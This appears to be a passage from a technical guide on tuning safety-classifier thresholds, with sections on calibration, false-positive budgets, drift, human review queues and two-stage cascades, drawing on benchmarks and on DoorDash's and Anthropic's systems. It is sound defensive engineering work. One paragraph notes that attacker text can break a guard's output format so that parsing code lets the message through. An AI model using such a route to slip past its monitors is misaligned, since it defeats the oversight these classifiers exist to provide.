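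In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tried a range of thresholds on prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 peaked near a threshold of 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. Changing the threshold had very little effect on Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model, which tended to flag too much even at high thresholds.

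If a guard's scores are perfectly calibrated, F1 peaks at a threshold equal to half the highest F1 the guard can reach. That threshold is never above 0.5, so a peak below 0.5 doesn't by itself show miscalibration. But if the scores were calibrated, a peak at 0.1 would mean a best F1 of only 0.2. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67 on data that is half unsafe, as two of the benchmark's three parts roughly are. The two guards' scores must therefore be too low for many of these unsafe texts.

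This doesn't make 0.1 a good default either. Unsafe messages are rarer in ordinary traffic than in a balanced benchmark, so false alarms reduce F1 more, and the best threshold on the benchmark is usually too low for that traffic.

Lek and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 to compare guards because operators often don't know how common unsafe messages are. They add that guards learn from mixtures of datasets with different ratios of unsafe to safe texts, so no single ratio is built into them.

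This is a good reason to use 0.5 in a comparison, where tuning each guard on the test data would inflate its results. It is a weaker reason for an operator to keep 0.5, because an operator can meet a false-alarm budget without knowing the ratio, using safe messages, which most running services have plenty of. The objection is strongest before launch, when an operator has no traffic and has to start with a default or a public dataset.

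Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* suggests a threshold of 0.3 for a strict service and 0.7 for a lenient one. In its example, a children's education platform receives a request for a scary story about people-eating monsters. The request scores 0.531, so the strict and default thresholds flag it but the lenient one does not. These values illustrate the trade-off, but an operator still has to measure the FPR at each threshold.

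### How many safe messages are enough?

With 300 safe messages, an FPR of 1% rests on three errors. Larger samples narrow the range of plausible values:

| Safe messages | False alarms | Measured FPR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 1% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

An operator needs to test a guard on about 3,000 safe messages without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that its false positive rate (FPR) is below 0.1%. A guard with a 0.1% FPR has a 0.999^n chance of raising no false alarms in n safe messages, and this chance falls to 5% at n = 2,995. If the guard raises one false alarm, the operator needs about 4,700 messages.

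These figures assume the messages are independent. A sample of 3,000 messages from 50 users, or 3,000 variations on one template, provides much less evidence.

### When scores crowd near 0 and 1

When a guard gives most messages a score close to 0 or 1, a tiny change in the threshold can change the verdict on many of them. Raising the threshold from 0.999 to 0.9999 increases the required gap between the two verdict logits by 2.3, slightly more than the 2.2 increase from raising it from 0.5 to 0.9.

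Suppose that, out of 10,000 safe messages, 60 have a logit gap above 8 and another 200 are spread evenly between 7 and 8. A threshold of 7.8 flags 100 messages, for an FPR of 1%. If a software change then raises every gap by 0.2, the same threshold flags 140, for an FPR of 1.4%. Yet the softmax score of a message whose gap was 7.8 rises only from 0.9996 to 0.9997.

Routine changes can shift scores, including quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Hugging Face's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B INT8*, a page for a third-party 8-bit version, recommends that version as the safest of four builds "when the yes/no margin matters". The page gives no measurement to support this, so an operator should compare the builds on its own safe sample.

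Prompt changes can have much larger effects. Hu tested four models on three benchmarks to see whether changing the prompt would switch a model's errors from mainly false alarms to mainly misses, or the reverse. Rewording the policy left the main type of error unchanged in 11 of the 12 cases. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed it in four cases, all with Gemma 2 or OLMo 2, which would make the old threshold useless in those cases.

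The choice of threshold also depends on the code that reads the score. Mistral's guide includes two versions of this code, and both look for "yes" and "no" among the 20 most likely tokens. If one is missing, the first version sets its log-probability to −1 billion and the second to −10. When "yes" is almost certain and "no" is missing, the first returns exactly 1 and the second returns 0.99995. A threshold of 0.9999 works with both versions, but 0.99999 would flag nothing with the second.

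The difference is more serious when both tokens are missing, which could happen if an attacker's text makes the guard depart from its output format. The first version then divides zero by zero and stops with an error. The second returns exactly 0.5, which does not exceed the default threshold, so the message passes.

Setting the threshold on the logit gap, calculated in 32-bit precision, avoids the rounding problem. It doesn't protect against changes to the weights, template, policy wording or code, so the operator should rescore its safe sample after any of these.

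### Categories and languages

Different harms can need different thresholds because missing some does more damage than missing others. In an example from Mistral's guide, an insult that ends in a vague threat scores 0.007 for hate speech, 0.998 for harassment and 0.798 for threats. An operator who tolerates rudeness might set the threshold at 0.999 for harassment but 0.3 for threats.

When each category has its own threshold, the thresholds need to be set together to limit the total false positive rate. If each of ten categories has a rate of at most 0.1%, the total can't exceed 1%. An operator can measure all ten rates on the same sample of safe messages, because a message that violates no policy is a possible false alarm for each category. Measuring recall requires unsafe examples of each harm, and an operator may have only a handful for rare harms.

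Each language needs its own sample of safe messages, because an overall FPR can hide large differences between languages. If 90% of safe traffic is in English with an FPR of 0.5%, and 10% is in Thai with an FPR of 5.5%, the overall FPR is 1%, but the model flags safe Thai messages 11 times as often as safe English ones.

Separate thresholds can equalise those rates, but they can't improve a weaker ranking. In Tasawong and colleagues' tests, average AUPRC on prompts was 5 to 6 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English, and Tamil and Burmese had the lowest scores. On general safety prompts, Llama Guard 4 fell from 92.6 in English to 84.6 in the Southeast Asian languages, while Llama Guard 3 fell only from 93.9 to 90.4. An operator running Llama Guard 4 for many users in the region would gain more from changing the guard than from adjusting its threshold.

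### Drift and model updates

Traffic changes as users, slang and attacks change, so a threshold that met the budget in one month can exceed it in the next. The share of messages flagged is a warning sign that is easy to monitor. If a service with 100,000 messages a day normally has 1,890 flags, chance alone should rarely move the count by more than about 90, so a day with 2,100 flags deserves attention. The count alone doesn't show whether harm or false alarms increased, so reviewers need to label some of the new flags. They should also read a random sample of passed messages, because a new kind of harm that the guard misses may not change the count.

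A new version of a guard needs a new threshold even if its benchmark results are better, because a score of 0.84 may not mean the same thing in both versions. DoorDash, a delivery company, tests moderation models in shadow mode, where a model scores real traffic but its verdicts have no effect. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes a two-week trial of an image model in which staff reviewed the flagged images and a sample of the others. The model raised too many false alarms, so DoorDash chose a different one, which gives a confidence score for each of many subcategories, and adjusted its thresholds over several rounds of manual review.

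For voice calls, DoorDash ran the new system on all calls but took no automatic action until reviewers found the results reliable. In a later talk, *After It Works*, Pereira adds backtesting to these methods. The company runs a changed model or prompt on historical data before relying on it. This also lets an operator find the new version's threshold before switching to it.

### Which messages should a person review?

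An operator can accept the guard's most confident verdicts automatically and send the rest to reviewers. The share accepted automatically is the coverage, and the error rate within that share is the selective risk. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

The area under this curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Suppose five verdicts, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Automating only the first one or two gives a risk of 0, automating three gives 1/3, four gives 1/4, and all five gives 2/5. The AURC is the average of these five risks, or about 0.20. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the AURC would be roughly the overall error rate, here 0.40.

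Hu calculated these curves for six general-purpose models. The table shows four of the models, with the error rate before review and the error rate among the automated half when people review the other half. The fourth column and Mistral 7B's error after review are calculated from Hu's figures.

| Model | Error, all automated | Error, half reviewed | Share of errors sent to reviewers | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
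| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% | 0.048 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% | 0.082 |
| Mistral 7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 76% | 0.137 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 62% | 0.246 |

Sending a random half of the verdicts to reviewers would catch about 50% of the errors, so OLMo 2's confidence adds little when choosing which verdicts to review. Yet OLMo 2 had the lowest calibration error of the five models that Hu ranks. Temperature scaling would not help, because it doesn't change how the verdicts rank by confidence. Token probabilities gave a better area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) than stated confidence for all six models, and they also outperformed agreement between several sampled answers. The four dedicated guards had better average calibration but not a consistently better AURC.

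Sending only low-confidence verdicts to review also misses most of the errors a guard makes with high confidence. Lek and colleagues counted wrong verdicts with more than 90% confidence and found that Qwen3Guard made substantially more of them than LLaDA-Guard, even though Qwen3Guard had the better AUPRC.

Ambiguous messages can escape review for the same reason. Tasawong and colleagues labelled a text "sensitive" when their annotators reached no clear majority. The three models they examined often scored such texts as clearly safe or clearly harmful, so a review queue limited to middling scores would miss many of the texts that people disagree about.

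If scores are calibrated, the losses from each outcome can determine which messages to review. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss 9 and a review 0.3, and reviewers are always right. Let p be the probability that a message is harmful. Passing the message has the lowest expected loss when 9p is below 0.3, or p is below 0.033. Blocking it has the lowest expected loss when 1 − p is below 0.3, or p is above 0.70. Reviewers should therefore see everything from 0.033 to 0.70, a range centred well below 0.5. Sorting by confidence would treat scores of 0.05 and 0.95 alike, although only the message scoring 0.05 needs review here.

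### Comparing guards by cost

Hu also compared the general-purpose models by the expected cost of their errors:

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Hu calculated which model had the lowest weighted error when harmful items made up 1% to 50% of traffic and a miss counted 1, 5 or 10 times as much as a false alarm. Qwen2.5-32B was best in nine of the 15 combinations. OLMo 2, which misses 54% of harmful items but rarely raises a false alarm, was best in five where harmful items were rare. Gemma 2 was best only when half the traffic was harmful and a miss counted ten times as much as a false alarm.

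The map omits the option of using no guard, which has an expected loss of π × λ. At an unsafe share of 1% and λ = 10, that loss is 0.10, compared with 0.151 for OLMo 2. Using no guard also has a lower loss in all five combinations where OLMo 2 has the lowest loss among the models, so none of the models is worth using there at its default threshold. This is because even OLMo 2 flags about 10% of benign items. Hu's comparison uses each model's default verdicts, and a higher threshold might make several of the models worthwhile.

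### A fast classifier before a slow guard

In a two-stage system, also called a cascade, a fast classifier checks every message and passes only suspicious or uncertain ones to a slower guard. If the stages run in sequence, the average latency is

average latency = t1 + e × t2

where t1 and t2 are the times for the two stages and e is the share of messages that the first stage escalates. Minko and colleagues measured 20 ms for their encoder and 744 ms for WildGuard. If the encoder escalates 10% of traffic, the average is 20 + 0.1 × 744, or about 94 ms, compared with 744 ms for WildGuard alone. The average conceals two very different waits, since 90% of messages take 20 ms and 10% take 764 ms.

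A cascade saves time only if e is below 1 − t1/t2. That limit is 97% with WildGuard as the second stage, but 61% with YuFeng-XGuard, because YuFeng-XGuard takes just 51 ms. Minko and colleagues' PolyGuard test, described earlier, used YuFeng-XGuard as the second stage. The table adds the results for responses and for a lower confidence cut-off. The latencies below are calculated from their single-request times.

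| System | Prompts escalated | Prompt F1 | Average latency | Responses escalated | Response F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 0% | 66.2 | 20 ms | 0% | 49.1 |
| Cascade, cut-off 95% | 43% | 77.4 | 42 ms | 35% | 65.0 |
| Cascade, cut-off 99% | 62% | 81.1 | 52 ms | 58% | 70.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard alone | – | 85.8 | 51 ms | – | 79.2 |

With the 99% cut-off, the cascade is less accurate on prompts than YuFeng-XGuard alone and slightly slower. It still saves computation because 38% of the prompts never reach the large model. Ordinary traffic probably contains more easy messages than this multilingual benchmark, so an operator might escalate a much smaller share.

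Because the second stage can remove the first stage's false alarms but can't recover its misses, the first threshold should be low enough to catch nearly all unsafe messages. For example, suppose 1,000 of 100,000 messages are unsafe, and the first stage escalates 950 unsafe messages and 9,050 safe ones. If the second stage then flags 90% of the escalated unsafe messages (855) and 5% of the escalated safe ones (about 453), the system has 85.5% recall, a false positive rate of 0.46% and 65% precision.

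Unsafe messages make up 9.5% of the second stage's input, compared with 1% of all traffic, and the safe messages that reach it are unusually hard to classify. An operator should set the second threshold using escalated messages, because a threshold set on random traffic would give the wrong FPR. A reasoning guard is not necessarily the best choice for this stage, since reasoning reduced recall even at 5% FPR in the tests described earlier.

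### DoorDash's and Anthropic's two-stage systems

DoorDash checks millions of chat messages between customers and couriers each day. According to Pereira, its first system had three layers. A free moderation API with an extremely low threshold cleared about 90% of messages, a fast language model checked the rest, and 0.2% reached a slower, more precise model. After several months, the company used about 10 million data points from this system to train its own classifier, which replaced the first two layers.

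That classifier now handles 99.8% of messages alone. Most take under 300 ms, but flagged ones can take up to three seconds. If every cleared message took 300 ms and every escalated one took three seconds, the average would be about 305 ms. Low- and medium-severity incidents have halved since launch, but Pereira gives no recall or false-positive rate. The first layer could therefore still be clearing abusive messages without the company knowing how many.

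Anthropic's systems check exchanges with its Claude chatbots for help with weapons of mass destruction. In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. Because the first stage ran on every exchange, it accounted for about 77% of the total compute (0.33 / (0.33 + 0.10)). Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that a high false-positive rate is acceptable in such a first stage because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

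This cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single classifier it replaced. Newer models and software cut the cost by a factor of three, so adding the first stage cut it by only a further factor of about 1.8.

Because the first stage dominated the cost, the team next replaced it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the chatbot's own internal states and costs almost nothing extra. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, the final score combines both stages' logits, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the larger classifier. The table gives compute relative to the older design, which had separate classifiers for prompts and responses:

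| System | Relative compute | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports that the added compute fell from 23.7% for its original classifiers to about 1%, and that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The compute saving is large against either baseline, but the fall in refusals is only about a third when measured from the 0.073% in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, and the earlier cascade refused fewer queries than the final system. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that were refused, and some of those refusals may have been correct, so it is close to an upper limit on the false-positive rate.
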